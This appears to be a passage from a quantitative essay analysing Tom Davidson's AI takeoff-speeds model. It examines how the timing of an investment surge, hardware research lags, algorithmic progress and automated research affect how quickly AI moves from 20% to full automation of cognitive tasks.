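Only one entry is below a year, and it requires all three conditions. Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude. Even if a buyer acquired 100 times more chips overnight, the remaining two orders of magnitude would take five years at the ordinary rate.

A purchase on that scale was roughly possible when he wrote. NVIDIA's data-centre business took in about $10 billion in 2022, and training PaLM cost about $10 million. Half of that year's chips, used for four months of a two-year working life, would have supplied about $800 million of computation, 80 times PaLM's cost. AI was far from automating 20% of tasks at the time, so the result would have been a much better language model and probably an early wake-up.

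The danger is greatest if full automation needs relatively little compute, because the gap is then narrower and there are more unused chips. Davidson's best guess for the gap is two to three orders of magnitude if full automation needs 1e30 FLOP, and five to six if it needs 1e38 or more. Lower requirements also mean that AI reaches 20% automation sooner, possibly before 2030, when he thought there might be room to scale up by as much as three orders of magnitude.

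### Scaling up early

Companies could rule out the one-buyer scenario by scaling up training runs before AI reaches 20%, leaving no room for a rush. The downside of the slower takeoff would depend on whether the bigger runs trigger the wake-up early, as Davidson warns they might.

Suppose companies raise the largest training run's share of the world's chips about sevenfold early on, using up the example's 0.86 orders of magnitude of room. The other kinds of spending might speed up at several different times.

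| What happens | AI reaches 20% | Full automation | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early scale-up, trigger at 20% | 8.0 years | 15.9 years | 7.9 years |
| Early scale-up, other spending speeds up in year 8 as before | 4.6 years | 15.9 years | 11.3 years |
| Early scale-up, other spending speeds up at 20% | 4.6 years | 14.6 years | 10.0 years |
| Early scale-up wakes everyone at once, at 1% | 2.9 years | 12.9 years | 10.0 years |

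If nobody else reacts, the early scale-up lengthens takeoff by 3.4 years without changing the arrival date, because the rising share contributes the same total growth whenever it happens. This is the best case for scaling up early, but investors would have to ignore AI for more than three years after it could do 20% of cognitive work. If they react at 20%, takeoff is 2.1 years longer and full automation comes 1.3 years sooner. If they react to the scale-up immediately, takeoff is still 2.1 years longer, but full automation comes three years sooner.

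Competitors would likely notice if a company took seven times as large a share of the world's chips, so the last row is probably closer to what would happen than the second.

### The compute overhang argument

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for short timelines partly on these grounds in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was AGI soon with a slow takeoff. They thought short timelines made coordination easier and a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang", meaning less computing power that developers could use for AI but haven't yet. He argued that a slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment and to adapt.

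The example supports Altman if AI comes sooner because companies spent early. If AI comes sooner because full automation needs less compute than people thought, takeoff should be faster, since the gap is probably narrower and training runs have had less time to use up the available chips. Altman's sentence is about short timelines in general, but it is right only in the first case.

People also use "compute overhang" to mean different things. In the forum discussion *Taboo "compute overhang"*, one participant defines a version that applies after AGI as how much more capable a system could become if AI researchers found better algorithms for the same amount of training compute. The participant thinks short timelines clearly make this overhang smaller, and that Altman may have meant this version. It would affect how quickly AI goes beyond human ability, which happens after takeoff, as Davidson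 measures it, has ended.

Altman also wanted the world to make far more chips, and *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* contrasts this with his argument about the overhang. Whether the two conflict depends on who gets the chips. If the largest training run grows as fast as the world's chip supply, its share stays the same and so does the room for scale-up. If the supply doubles and the new chips go to other uses, the room for scale-up grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude, and a rush starting at 20% shortens takeoff by about nine months.

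Commenters on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* also argued about whether pausing AI development would create an overhang. One claims that a ban on large training runs would lead to catch-up growth, because chips would keep getting cheaper during the ban. Another suspects that the argument takes the arrival date as fixed, in which case a later start obviously means a shorter takeoff.

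In Davidson's model, more and cheaper chips together add about 41% a year to compute before the trigger, so a three-year ban would store up about half an order of magnitude of compute growth. Takeoff would be about 1.3 years shorter if developers caught up entirely after AI reached 20% automation, but no shorter if they caught up before then.

Critics also object to an older version of the argument, which is more about running AI systems than training them. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page on the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI, calls it "a pretty bad argument". According to this argument, if the smartest AIs need nearly all the world's computing hardware, no single breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of them thinking at enormous speed. Change would be gradual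 as long as the smartest AIs were always using a sizable fraction of that hardware.

Training an AGI takes so much more computation than running it that anyone able to train the first one could immediately run very many copies. In Davidson's example, an AGI takes 1e32 FLOP to train over four months. Its developers could then run about 100 million copies on a tenth of the training hardware, with each copy using 1e16 FLOP a second. Spending early to use up the world's spare chips could slow the approach to AGI, which is the period that takeoff duration measures, but it would not prevent developers from running a huge number of copies once they got there.

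### Whether a slower takeoff is worth an earlier one

Davidson gives several reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. People would have longer to notice signs of danger and respond. Researchers would have longer to study AI that resembles the dangerous systems without being dangerous itself, and he thinks safety work on such systems will be especially useful. AI progress would also have more time to spread, making it less likely that one group gains a large enough lead to dominate everyone else.

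In the example, moving the trigger from 20% to 1% lengthens takeoff by 2.1 years but shortens the period before AI reaches 20% by 5.1 years. Each year added to takeoff therefore removes about 2.4 years from the earlier period. With the faster background growth of 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, calculated from Davidson's rates, it removes about 1.9.

An early trigger is therefore better only if a year of takeoff is worth at least twice as much as a year beforehand. It might be, since safety researchers could learn more in one year with an AI that does a third of all cognitive work than in several years with much weaker systems. But the earlier years allow for work that can't be rushed, which Davidson says includes safety work, movement building and other preparation. The extra takeoff years also help only if people use them well. The page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website describes the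 world as too far from a solution to alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. On that view, losing three years overall is serious.

A trigger later than 20% looks better because it makes takeoff longer and delays full automation. But investors would have to pass up trillions of dollars, so a later trigger is more likely to come from government limits on spending than from markets.

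### Effects that push the other way

Three fixed growth rates leave out several effects that would shorten takeoff after an early trigger. With a trigger at 1%, the example's takeoff lasts ten years because effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year throughout. To shorten it to the 7.9 years that a trigger at 20% gives, these effects would have to raise average growth to about 0.51 orders of magnitude a year, about 25 percentage points a year faster than the example assumes.

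More chip production alone probably couldn't supply this, because the fastest growth in chip spending that Davidson finds plausible is only 18 percentage points above his best guess. With an early trigger, some of the delay in building up a large stock of new chips would also occur before AI reached 20% automation, although Davidson says that delay slows takeoff only slightly.

Automated research could supply more, since an early trigger gives companies time to assign a large share of the world's computing power to it before takeoff begins. Hardware research is the most likely source of the missing 25 points. Spending on it takes more than a decade to affect chips fully, so much of the improvement would arrive during takeoff with a trigger at 1%, but after full automation with a trigger at 20%.

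## How the trigger interacts with hardware progress

The world can get more computation by making more chips or by making better ones, and the spending trigger affects both. In the Full Takeoff Model, growth in chip production rises only slightly after the trigger, from about 20% a year to 22%. Growth in hardware research spending jumps from 4% or 5% a year to 17%, but that research takes more than a decade to fully affect chips. An early trigger gives the research time to speed up takeoff, but it also slows takeoff if training runs finish taking over the world's spare chips too soon.

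### How quickly chip production can grow

Davidson expects factory capacity, more than willingness to pay, to limit the supply of chips after the trigger. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of someone trying to spend $100 billion on AI chips in 2022. The industry couldn't have made that many, and a buyer who insisted on spending it all would have ended up with ordinary processors that are much worse at AI. The 22% is therefore a guess at how fast factories can expand, and it leaves out any rise in chip prices.

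Davidson got the 22% by averaging three comparisons, which cover a wide range. TSMC's revenue grew at 14% a year between 2011 and 2021, and at 29% in the last two of those years. Munitions output in the Second World War mostly grew at 20% to 45% a year. A chip factory takes two to five years to build. If the number of factories doubled in that time, output would grow at 14% to 35% a year.

Davidson gives a reason to think each comparison overstates how fast chip production could grow. TSMC can take customers and staff from its rivals, which the industry as a whole can't do. Wartime governments refitted existing factories to make munitions, but nobody can refit a car plant to make advanced chips. He also finds it aggressive to assume that the number of factories could double in the time it takes to build one. But he expects demand for chips after the trigger to be much stronger than the demand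 that drove TSMC's recent growth.

Raising growth in chip production from 20% to 22% a year results in only about 1.2 times as many chips after ten years. If production would otherwise have grown at 6%, as the industry's revenue did between 2012 and 2020, raising growth to 22% results in five times as many. The trigger's effect on chip production therefore depends mostly on how fast production would have grown anyway.

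### Why better chips come late

Computation per dollar doubles r times each time cumulative hardware research doubles, and Davidson's best guess for r is 5.2. The growth rate of computation per dollar is therefore r times the growth rate of cumulative research.

The trigger immediately raises the growth rate of annual research, but the growth rate of cumulative research catches up slowly. If cumulative research is growing at a rate s when the trigger fires, one year's research is a fraction s of the total, so the total equals 1/s years of research at the current pace. At 5% a year, the total equals 20 years of research.

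From then on, annual research grows at a rate b. After t years it is e^(bt) times as large as at the trigger, and the extra research since the trigger adds up to (e^(bt) − 1)/b years' worth. Dividing annual research by the total gives the total's growth rate:

g(total) = e^(bt) / [1/s + (e^(bt) − 1)/b]

With s at 5%, b at 17% and r at 5.2, the formula gives these results.

| Years after the trigger | Annual research, compared with the trigger year | Total research, in years at the trigger-year pace | Growth of the total | Growth of computation per dollar |
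|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20 | 5% | 26% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 28 | 8% | 44% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 46 | 12% | 61% |
| 20 | 30 | 190 | 16% | 82% |

Growth in computation per dollar approaches 88% a year but is still short of it after 20 years. Five years after the trigger, a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation as it would have if research had kept growing at 5%. It buys nearly six times as much after ten years and nearly 700 times as much after 20.

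The starting rate of 5% is likely to fall. Annual spending on semiconductor research grew at about 10% a year in earlier decades but only 4% or 5% more recently, so growth in cumulative spending was about 6% and slowing when Davidson wrote. His model therefore implies that hardware progress will keep slowing until the trigger fires. Ten years after that, computation per dollar grows at 66% a year if cumulative spending was growing at 6% when the trigger fired, and at 55% if that growth had slowed to 4%.

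Chips also accumulate, because each year's production adds to the stock in use, but the stock adjusts much faster. Davidson assumes that the world's stock of chips is only about twice a year's production. If growth in annual output of computing power rose from 46% to 66% a year, the growth rate of the stock would make about two-thirds of that change within two years. The growth rate of total research makes about a tenth of its eventual change in the same time.

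Better chips also take time to manufacture after they are designed, whereas developers can run a better algorithm on existing chips immediately. The Full Takeoff Model has an optional delay for this. A one-year delay is a reasonable average, since some improvements need a new factory and others don't. The delay could be longer if progress were so fast that the makers of chip-printing machines also had to build new factories.

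### The lag against the spending rush

In the worked example so far, effective compute grows at a constant 0.4 orders of magnitude a year once training runs stop taking a larger share of the world's chips. With the lag, growth starts lower and climbs. In the next table, chip production grows 22% a year after the trigger, algorithms improve 31% a year, and computation per dollar follows the formula above. The largest run's share of chips grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year until it reaches its limit. As before, AI needs two orders of magnitude more effective compute to go from 1% of tasks to 20%, then another four to reach 100%. The calculations leave out AI's own contribution to research.

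| Room for scale-up | Takeoff, trigger at 1% | Takeoff, trigger one order past 1% | Takeoff, trigger at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 years | 8.8 years | 9.6 years |
| Half an order | 8.5 years | 9.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 1 order | 8.6 years | 8.1 years | 7.5 years |
| 2 orders | 6.6 years | 6.0 years | 5.8 years |

The first row shows the effect of hardware alone. With a trigger at 1%, research spending has been growing quickly for about five years when AI reaches 20% of tasks, so computation per dollar is already improving at 44% a year, compared with 26% with a trigger at 20%. The earlier trigger shortens takeoff by 1.4 years.

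More room for scale-up makes a later trigger more likely to give the shorter takeoff, because more of the rush then falls between 20% and full automation. The two effects balance when the share of chips can grow about threefold, or half an order of magnitude, and a later trigger gives the shorter takeoff only when the share can grow more than that. The model's median is about one order of magnitude, so with Davidson's best guesses a later trigger shortens takeoff, but only by about a year, compared with about two years when growth after the rush was constant.

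Moving the trigger later can either lengthen or shorten takeoff. With half an order of magnitude of room, takeoff is longest when the trigger comes one order of magnitude past 1%. The spending rush is then nearly over by the time AI reaches 20%, but hardware research has had only about a year and a half of faster growth. Davidson's 6% trigger lies between the first two columns, so it may have the disadvantages of both extremes.

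Moving AI from 1% to 20% might take four orders of magnitude, which is closer to Davidson's own view than the two orders his curve assumes. Hardware research then has more than seven years to speed up before takeoff begins. If the move takes only one order of magnitude, takeoff lasts 7.8 years with a trigger at 1% and 7.5 years with a trigger at 20%, so the two effects nearly cancel.

The lag also makes the arrival date more sensitive to the trigger. Before the trigger, effective compute grows at 71% a year if chip production grows at 20%, computation per dollar at 26% and algorithms at 25%. With one order of magnitude of room, full automation comes 11.6 years after AI reaches 1% of tasks if the trigger is at 1%, and 14.0 years after that point if the trigger is at 20%. The earlier trigger brings full automation forward by 2.4 years, compared with 1.5 years if growth after the rush were a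 constant 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Research spending speeds progress most in its later years, so starting it earlier puts more of those years before full automation.

All of these takeoffs are shorter than the 14 years in Davidson's simulation without AI automation, which includes more sources of delay. The differences between triggers are more reliable than the durations.

### How much research buys

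Davidson estimates r by dividing past growth in computation per dollar by past growth in total research spending, adjusted for inflation. The estimate depends on the years he uses.

| Period | Growth of total research | Growth of computation per dollar | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 |
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 |

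He takes the GPU figure as his median. He thinks r could be higher if the returns to research recover to their longer-run level, or lower if they are now below their 2008–2018 level. An r of 5.2 still means diminishing returns, with each doubling of computation per dollar taking about 14% more research than the one before. At an r of 4.3, each doubling takes about 17% more.

A higher r shortens takeoff wherever the trigger is, and shortens it more when the trigger is early. With one order of magnitude of room, raising r from 4.3 to 6.7 shortens takeoff from 9.3 to 7.6 years for a trigger at 1%, and from 8.0 to 6.8 years for a trigger at 20%. The balance point stays at about half an order of magnitude of room for both values of r, so uncertainty about r affects the length of takeoff more than it affects the choice between an early and a late trigger.

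The growth rate of research spending matters more. Davidson would be surprised by anything under 8% or over 35% a year. He bases the upper figure on American space research, which grew 36% a year from a small base between 1954 and 1966. If spending grew 8% a year, computation per dollar would be growing about 33% a year ten years after the trigger. If spending grew 35% a year, it would be growing about 150% a year. Spending growth of 35% is hard to believe for long, since it would mean doubling the semiconductor research workforce every two years.

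Predicted hardware progress also depends on which research the model counts. Davidson uses the whole semiconductor industry's research budget of about $70 billion to $80 billion. Research aimed at AI chips was perhaps a few billion, while computing and electronics research, some of which eventually feeds into chips, might be $400 billion. He thinks the narrow budget matters more in the short run, when companies can adapt existing manufacturing processes to AI, and the broad one matters more in the long run, when progress needs new kinds of hardware. So the model may underestimate hardware progress at first and overestimate it later.

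Using the narrow budget would also shrink the trigger's effect. NVIDIA's research spending grew 14% a year between 2005 and 2021. If total research on AI chips grew at that rate, the 28% growth in GPU computation per dollar implies an r of only 2. Raising research growth to 17% would then add six percentage points to hardware progress. The model's large effect comes from comparing the trigger with the slow growth of the whole industry's budget, even though the companies designing AI chips were already raising theirs quickly.

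### Physical limits and crowded research

Computation per dollar can't improve forever, so the Full Takeoff Model lowers r by a fixed amount for each order of magnitude of progress until r reaches zero at the physical limit. If the limit is six orders of magnitude away and r starts at 2, r is 1 after three orders of magnitude of progress.

Davidson says this makes little difference to the results as long as the limit is at least 1e25 FLOP per dollar. When he wrote, $1 bought about 4e17 FLOP, or roughly an hour on a rented NVIDIA A100 chip, so that limit was a little over seven orders of magnitude away. If the trigger had fired at that price, growth in computation per dollar would have peaked at about 48% a year after roughly 12 years, well short of 88%, and then declined. If the limit is only one order of magnitude away, takeoff lengthens by about nine months for a trigger at 1% and by three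 months for a trigger at 20%. The effect is larger for an early trigger because takeoff then relies on the later years of hardware progress, when r has fallen further. A trigger in the 2030s would start closer to the limit, so the effect would be somewhat larger.

Duplicated work has a similar effect. If a lab doubles its staff, some of the new researchers will repeat others' work, so progress that year less than doubles. Davidson's rough guess is that effective research input equals spending raised to the power of two-thirds. The eventual growth rate stays at 88%, because if past research was partly wasted, the part that worked must have been more productive than it seemed, and the estimate of r rises to 7.8 to match. But the wait is one and a half times as long, so computation per dollar takes 15 years instead of ten to reach a 61% growth rate. With one order of room, this adds about four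 months to takeoff if the trigger is at 20% and about eight months if it is at 1%.

Hardware research also needs laboratories and test equipment, which by Davidson's best guess make up about 30% of its inputs. If these grow more slowly than the number of researchers, progress is slower still.

### A sudden increase in the research budget

The one-time jump in research spending that Davidson's model leaves out would shorten the wait, and he thinks it could make takeoff considerably faster.

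Suppose the world doubles its hardware research as soon as the trigger fires, then raises it by 17% a year. Annual research goes from 5% of the total to 10%, so computation per dollar immediately grows at 52% a year. Without the jump, reaching that rate would take about seven years. With one order of magnitude of room, the jump shortens takeoff from 8.6 years to 7.1 for a trigger at 1%, and from 7.5 to 6.0 for a trigger at 20%. That is about a year and a half in both cases, compared with 1.1 years from moving the trigger from 1% to 20%.

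Paying the same engineers twice as much produces no extra research, so Davidson's figures are for real inputs, such as the number of people adjusted for their skill. He thinks people from finance, physics and materials science could move into the field, and was struck by how quickly scientists turned to covid-19 in 2020, when the number of papers on it rose almost a hundredfold in six months. But he doubts that the newcomers to covid-19 research added nearly as much as the experts, and chip design probably takes longer to learn. A doubling of real inputs over three or four years, which is close to what 17% growth already gives, seems more plausible than an immediate one.

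### Supply in 2025 and 2026

Output of AI chips has grown quickly in recent years, but this is a poor test of the 22% figure, which applies to all the world's chips. In 2022, Davidson likewise gave little weight to the AI chip market's growth of about 30% a year, because manufacturers were probably making AI chips in place of other chips.

Suppose AI chips are a fifth of the chip industry's output and grow by 45% in a year, a continuous rate of 37%. If output of other chips stays the same, total output grows by only about 9%. Davidson's model counts the rest of the growth as a rise in the share of chips available for large training runs, so such a boom leaves less room to scale up later. Once most new chips are AI chips, AI chip output can grow only as fast as the industry expands. If the 37% rate continued after that, it would be near the top of Davidson's range of 10% to 40%. He considers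 it a weakness of his model that it doesn't separate AI chips from other chips.

Prices are also hard to interpret. The model treats all growth in chip spending as more chips, and all growth in computation per dollar as better chips. But in a boom, sellers can charge more, so computation per dollar rises more slowly than the chips improve, and spending rises faster than the number of chips.

Even two years of perfect price data couldn't show whether the trigger had fired. If it fired at the start of 2025, the formula predicts that computation per dollar will be growing at 33% a year by the start of 2027 (doubling every 2.1 years), compared with 26% without it (doubling every 2.7 years). One new generation of chips or a change in NVIDIA's prices could hide that difference. The change would appear much sooner in research budgets and factory construction.

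Power and memory can also stop new chips from adding much computation. In 2025 and 2026, TSMC expanded its capacity while data centres struggled to get enough electricity. At 22% a year, the number of new chips rises ninefold in ten years, and so does the electricity needed to run each year's output if each chip uses as much power as before. Chips that do more computation for the same power can ease this problem, but a memory shortage can hold them back too, because faster processors are of little use if memory can't supply data quickly enough.

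The Full Takeoff Model has no separate limit for either. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), adds adjustment costs, which make it expensive to expand computing capacity quickly, and allows for energy constraints and a ceiling on hardware efficiency. Adjustment costs spread the response to new demand over more years.

If shortages limit growth in chip production to 10% a year for the first five years after the trigger, effective compute ends up about a quarter of an order of magnitude lower. With one order of magnitude of room, this lengthens takeoff by about seven months if the trigger is at 20%. If the trigger is at 1%, it lengthens takeoff by only about three months, because more than half of the loss occurs before takeoff starts.

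## How the trigger interacts with algorithmic progress and automated research

The spending trigger speeds up human software research only a little, even though software has none of the factory delays that slow hardware. In Davidson's model, human software research grows at 20% a year before the trigger and 25% after it, which raises growth in algorithmic efficiency from 25% to 31%. Ten years after the trigger, algorithms are about 1.45 times as efficient as they would have been without it. Over the same ten years, the trigger's effect on hardware research lets a dollar buy nearly six times as much computation.

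The trigger's effect still depends heavily on algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve quickly regardless of the trigger, full automation is closer, so an earlier trigger brings it forward by less. Once AI does much of the research itself, its contribution can exceed that of any rise in human spending.

### Why human software research barely speeds up

According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, a buyer with $100 billion to spend would have been limited by the supply of software researchers as well as chips. There weren't enough good researchers to hire, and the field could grow only as fast as it attracted and trained them.

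The field was also already growing quickly. Davidson used figures from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted researchers publishing machine-learning papers and adjusted for salaries in their countries. Between 2012 and 2020, research input grew about 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. Davidson suspected that all three were too high and used the lowest. If research on language models was growing at 36%, a trigger that sets growth to 25% would slow it down. To be consistent, the takeoff model would then have to use a higher rate after the trigger, or leave the rate unchanged.

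Software therefore supplies only 6 of the 26 percentage points that the trigger adds to growth in effective compute once training runs have finished scaling up. Hardware research supplies 18 and chip production 2.

### Faster progress leaves less time to save

Moving the trigger one order of magnitude earlier saves 1/g0 − 1/g2 years, where g0 is growth in effective compute before the trigger and g2 is growth after the scale-up. If the trigger adds d to growth, then g2 = g0 + d and the saving is

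1/g0 − 1/(g0 + d) = d / (g0(g0 + d))

In the worked example, d is 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. The next table keeps that gain and raises the background growth.

| Growth before the trigger | Growth after the scale-up | Years saved per order of magnitude | Years saved by moving the trigger from 20% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
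| 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Tripling background growth from 0.25 to 0.75 cuts the time the trigger saves by a factor of almost seven, because each order of magnitude takes less time with or without the trigger, and the trigger speeds up growth by a smaller proportion.

Algorithms have probably been improving much faster than the model assumes. The model's continuous growth rate of 31% a year makes them 1.36 times as efficient each year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 2.8 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times.

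Epoch's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a higher central estimate, with better algorithms equivalent to multiplying training compute by about six each year. It puts many benchmarks on one capability scale and separates the part of each model's score that training compute explains from the part that it doesn't. The unexplained part of the best models' scores rose by 0.297 points a year. Multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7, adds 0.168 points, so better algorithms raised scores as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six, each year. The estimate is very sensitive to the 0.168 because it is in the exponent. For models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, the central estimate is a factor of nine a year, with a range from three to 40.

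*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a different method and estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5 times a year. It starts from the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR measures, and attributes to algorithms any increase that growth in compute doesn't explain. The method has the advantage of including post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. But its estimate of how much compute helps comes from only two families of models, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

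These figures need adjusting before they go into the table, because much of today's growth in training compute comes from AI taking a larger share of the world's chips, and the background rate has to exclude that. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in effective compute at about ten times a year, the product of yearly increases of 1.5 times in computation per dollar, 2.5 times in investment and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency. Replacing the investment growth with Davidson's 20% growth in chip production leaves about 0.74 orders of magnitude a year. At that rate, moving the trigger from 20% of tasks to 1% brings full automation forward by only about five months.

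If algorithms improve quickly because each unit of research achieves a lot, the trigger's modest boost to research input would matter more and the saving would be somewhat larger. For example, if research input grows 20% a year and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, efficiency must double about 5.5 times for each doubling of cumulative research. Raising research growth to 25% then adds about 27 percentage points to algorithmic progress, rather than 6, and raises d to 0.24, but the saving is still only about eight months. If algorithms improve quickly because companies are already hiring quickly, the trigger adds less than Davidson assumed and saves under five months.

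Progress on existing benchmarks may also overstate progress towards AI that can do every cognitive task. For this reason, Davidson halved the measured rate of improvement in image recognition. Halving the growth rate behind the threefold figure gives background growth of about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and the trigger then saves about a year. The three-year saving in the worked example therefore looks too high under recent estimates of algorithmic progress, even with their growth rate halved.

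### When automated research overtakes rising investment

Automated research can replace some of what the trigger does. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, research input is

I = L^(1 − f) × C^f

where L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute running AI researchers and f is the share of research tasks that AI does. The growth rate of I is then (1 − f) × g(L) + f × g(C).

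Davidson assumes that after the trigger, human software research grows 25% a year and effective compute grows roughly 100%. If AI does a fraction f of research tasks, it contributes f × 100% to research growth, which passes the human 25% when f is about a quarter. In hardware research, laboratories and equipment account for 30% of the input, so AI contributes 0.7 × f × 100%. This passes the 17% growth in human spending when f is also about a quarter.

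Automation takes longer to affect chip spending. Davidson assumes that chip spending speeds up only as much as the whole economy does, and physical capital accounts for about half of the economy's output. AI's contribution is therefore 0.5 × f × 100%, which exceeds the 22% growth in chip spending when f, the share of tasks AI does, reaches about 45%. All of these thresholds are somewhat low because the simple calculation ignores how unautomated tasks hold back the rest. For software, Davidson guesses that the real threshold is nearer 35%.

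Davidson expects research to be automated sooner than the rest of the economy. After a trigger at 6%, rising investment is therefore the main source of extra speed for perhaps a year or two, until automated research adds as much.

The same formula gives the growth of research if the trigger never fires. The next table assumes that effective compute grows by 66% without the trigger, which is the sum of the pre-trigger rates, and by Davidson's rough figure of 100% after it.

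| Share of research tasks AI does | Hardware research, no trigger | Hardware research, after trigger | Software research, no trigger | Software research, after trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 17% | 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 8% | 23% | 25% | 33% |
| 25% | 15% | 32% | 32% | 44% |
| 40% | 21% | 40% | 38% | 55% |

The trigger makes hardware research grow more than four times as fast if AI does no research tasks, but less than twice as fast if AI does 40% of them. At 40%, hardware research grows faster without the trigger than it would with the trigger and no automation. Investors who ignored AI until it could do 20% of all tasks would therefore delay full automation by less than the spending-only calculation suggests, because AI would already be doing much of the work their money would have paid for.

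### Takeoff with and without automated research

Davidson ran his simulation with and without the effect of automation. The table gives the number of years from 20% of tasks being automated to full automation.

| Scenario | With automation | Without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
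| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium timelines, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 |

In the medium case, automation shortens takeoff from 14 years to five. Both columns include the spending trigger, so 14 years is the length of takeoff with the extra spending alone. Moving the trigger from 1% to 20% changes takeoff by one or two years when only spending varies, so automated research has much more influence on how long takeoff lasts.

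Without automation, the short-timelines case takes longer than the medium one, probably because AI becomes capable while the world still has too few chips to replace every worker. The same case takes 8.8 years for research tasks alone, which have far fewer workers to replace. When chips are the constraint, the date at which chip production speeds up matters more.

The runs don't show the effect of moving the trigger, but they are enough for a rough estimate. Suppose that effective compute is growing by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year when AI reaches 20% of tasks, and that this growth rate then rises by the same proportion with each order of magnitude of effective compute. To cross the four-order gap in five years, growth has to reach about two orders of magnitude a year by the end. The next step is to add the worked example's spending rush, in which the largest run's share of the world's chips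 can still grow by 0.86 orders of magnitude.

| | Takeoff, trigger at 1% | Takeoff, trigger at 20% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth after the rush | 10.0 years | 7.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Growth that speeds up with automation | 5.0 years | 3.6 years | 1.4 years |

Automated research halves the length of takeoff but reduces the spending trigger's effect by only a third. The spending surge comes at the start of takeoff, when automated research is helping least, so the extra chips still save a good deal of time.

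For the arrival date, by contrast, an early spending rush helps more than a late one when research is automated, because bigger training runs sooner produce AI that can do research. In this example, moving the trigger from 20% to 1% brings full automation forward by 3.8 years, compared with 3.0 years when growth is constant. But automation also speeds up progress before AI reaches 20%. If it adds 0.05 orders of magnitude a year to growth on both sides of the trigger, each order of magnitude of trigger movement saves 1.1 years instead of 1.5, which cancels the extra gain.

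Automation also weakens the advantage that an early trigger gets from hardware research, because it shortens takeoff and that research is slow to produce results.

### The r = 1 threshold

If AI does all the software research, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then produce better algorithms. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative software research doubles.

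Davidson explains this with 1,000 AGIs on a fixed stock of chips that take a year to double the total research ever done. Algorithms are then 2^r times as efficient, so the chips can run 1,000 × 2^r AGIs. The next doubling of total research takes twice as much work, so it lasts 2/2^r years, or 2^(1 − r). (This ignores growth in the number of AGIs during each doubling.)

With r at 1.25, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the infinite series would finish in a little over six years. With r at 2.5, each takes 0.35 times as long, and the series would finish in about a year and a half. With r at 0.8, each takes 15% longer, and progress slows unless the world adds chips. Davidson calls the case where r is above 1 a software singularity, though in practice r would fall as algorithms approached their limits. Duplicated effort among researchers barely changes this threshold, just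 as it leaves the eventual pace of hardware progress unchanged.

The loop is weaker before research is fully automated, because AI supplies only a fraction f of research input. The condition in the simple formula above then becomes r × f > 1. With r at 1.25, AI would have to do 80% of software research before progress could sustain itself on fixed chips. With r at 2.5, 40% would be enough, which is about what Davidson expects when takeoff begins. A trigger at 6% of the economy's tasks is not close to either threshold, so firing it can't directly start a self-sustaining loop, though it can bring forward the date when AI is capable enough to start one.

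Davidson's value of r is uncertain, and he allows a range from 0.8 to 5. The computation needed to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which means efficiency grew 52% a year. Dividing that by the 20% growth in computer vision research gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson halved this estimate because researchers get quick feedback on ImageNet and would probably be less efficient at something nobody has done before.

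Raising r from 1.25 to 2.5 brings AGI forward by about three years and makes takeoff faster. Moving the trigger from 20% to 1% in the worked example brings AGI forward by the same amount. A higher r also makes the trigger matter less. Under Davidson's own growth rates, each tenfold reduction in the trigger brings AGI forward by about one year when r is 1.25 and about 0.7 years when r is 2.5.

More recent work puts r close to the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that can't easily substitute for one another, and holds chips and human researchers fixed. In this model, progress sustains itself only if two returns are both above 1. The first measures how quickly research makes AI more efficient at tasks it already does, and the second measures how quickly research removes the tasks that only humans can do.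 Both are needed because efficiency alone leaves the human tasks as a bottleneck, while automating more tasks without better efficiency leaves less computing power for each one.

He estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). Progress becomes self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them, and published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress take off, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

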